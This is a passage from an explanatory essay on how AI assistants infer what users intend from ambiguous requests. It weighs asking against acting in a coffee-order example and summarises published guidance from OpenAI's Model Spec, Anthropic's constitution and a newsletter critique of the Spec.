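The assistant could also order decaf and tell her in time to change it. Suppose the notice takes 10p worth of time to read and a correction costs £1. The expected cost is 10p plus 27% of £1, or 37p, which is less than the cost of a question. But if she overlooks the notice when the order is wrong, she loses the full £8. If she would overlook more than about one notice in fifteen, the assistant should ask.

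### What developers tell their models

AI companies can't give their models probabilities for every request, but they publish general guidance on interpreting what people want. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when specific instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend and accepting their oversight.

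*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to infer someone's intentions and preferences. Ana depends on an assistant that uses her history this way, but Ben's history would mislead the assistant unless it also considered whether he had that history in mind when he wrote.

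Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is the company's highest authority on how its Claude models should behave and plays a large part in their training. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to the goals and unstated standards behind them. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed.

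The constitution also suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a message, and choosing the response that works best across all of them. It recommends this mainly for requests that could be harmful, where Claude usually can't check who is asking. But the reasoning is the same as for acting on a mixture of levels. An assistant that has just met Ana or Ben can think about everyone who might write "two bags of coffee" after an order of decaf, and would probably decide to ask.

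Anthropic says it generally prefers broad principles to specific rules because models have to handle situations that nobody foresaw, but it grants that rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable. Predictability matters to someone like Ana, who has to know how the assistant will respond before she can safely leave anything out of a message. She could learn a fixed rule once and rely on it. An assistant that uses its judgment may understand more of her messages, but she can't be as sure in advance which ones.

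Guidance of this kind needs hard examples to be useful. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Spec much like the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that several considerations already point to the same answer in many of the added examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A better test would be two customers who send the same words after the same order but want different coffee.
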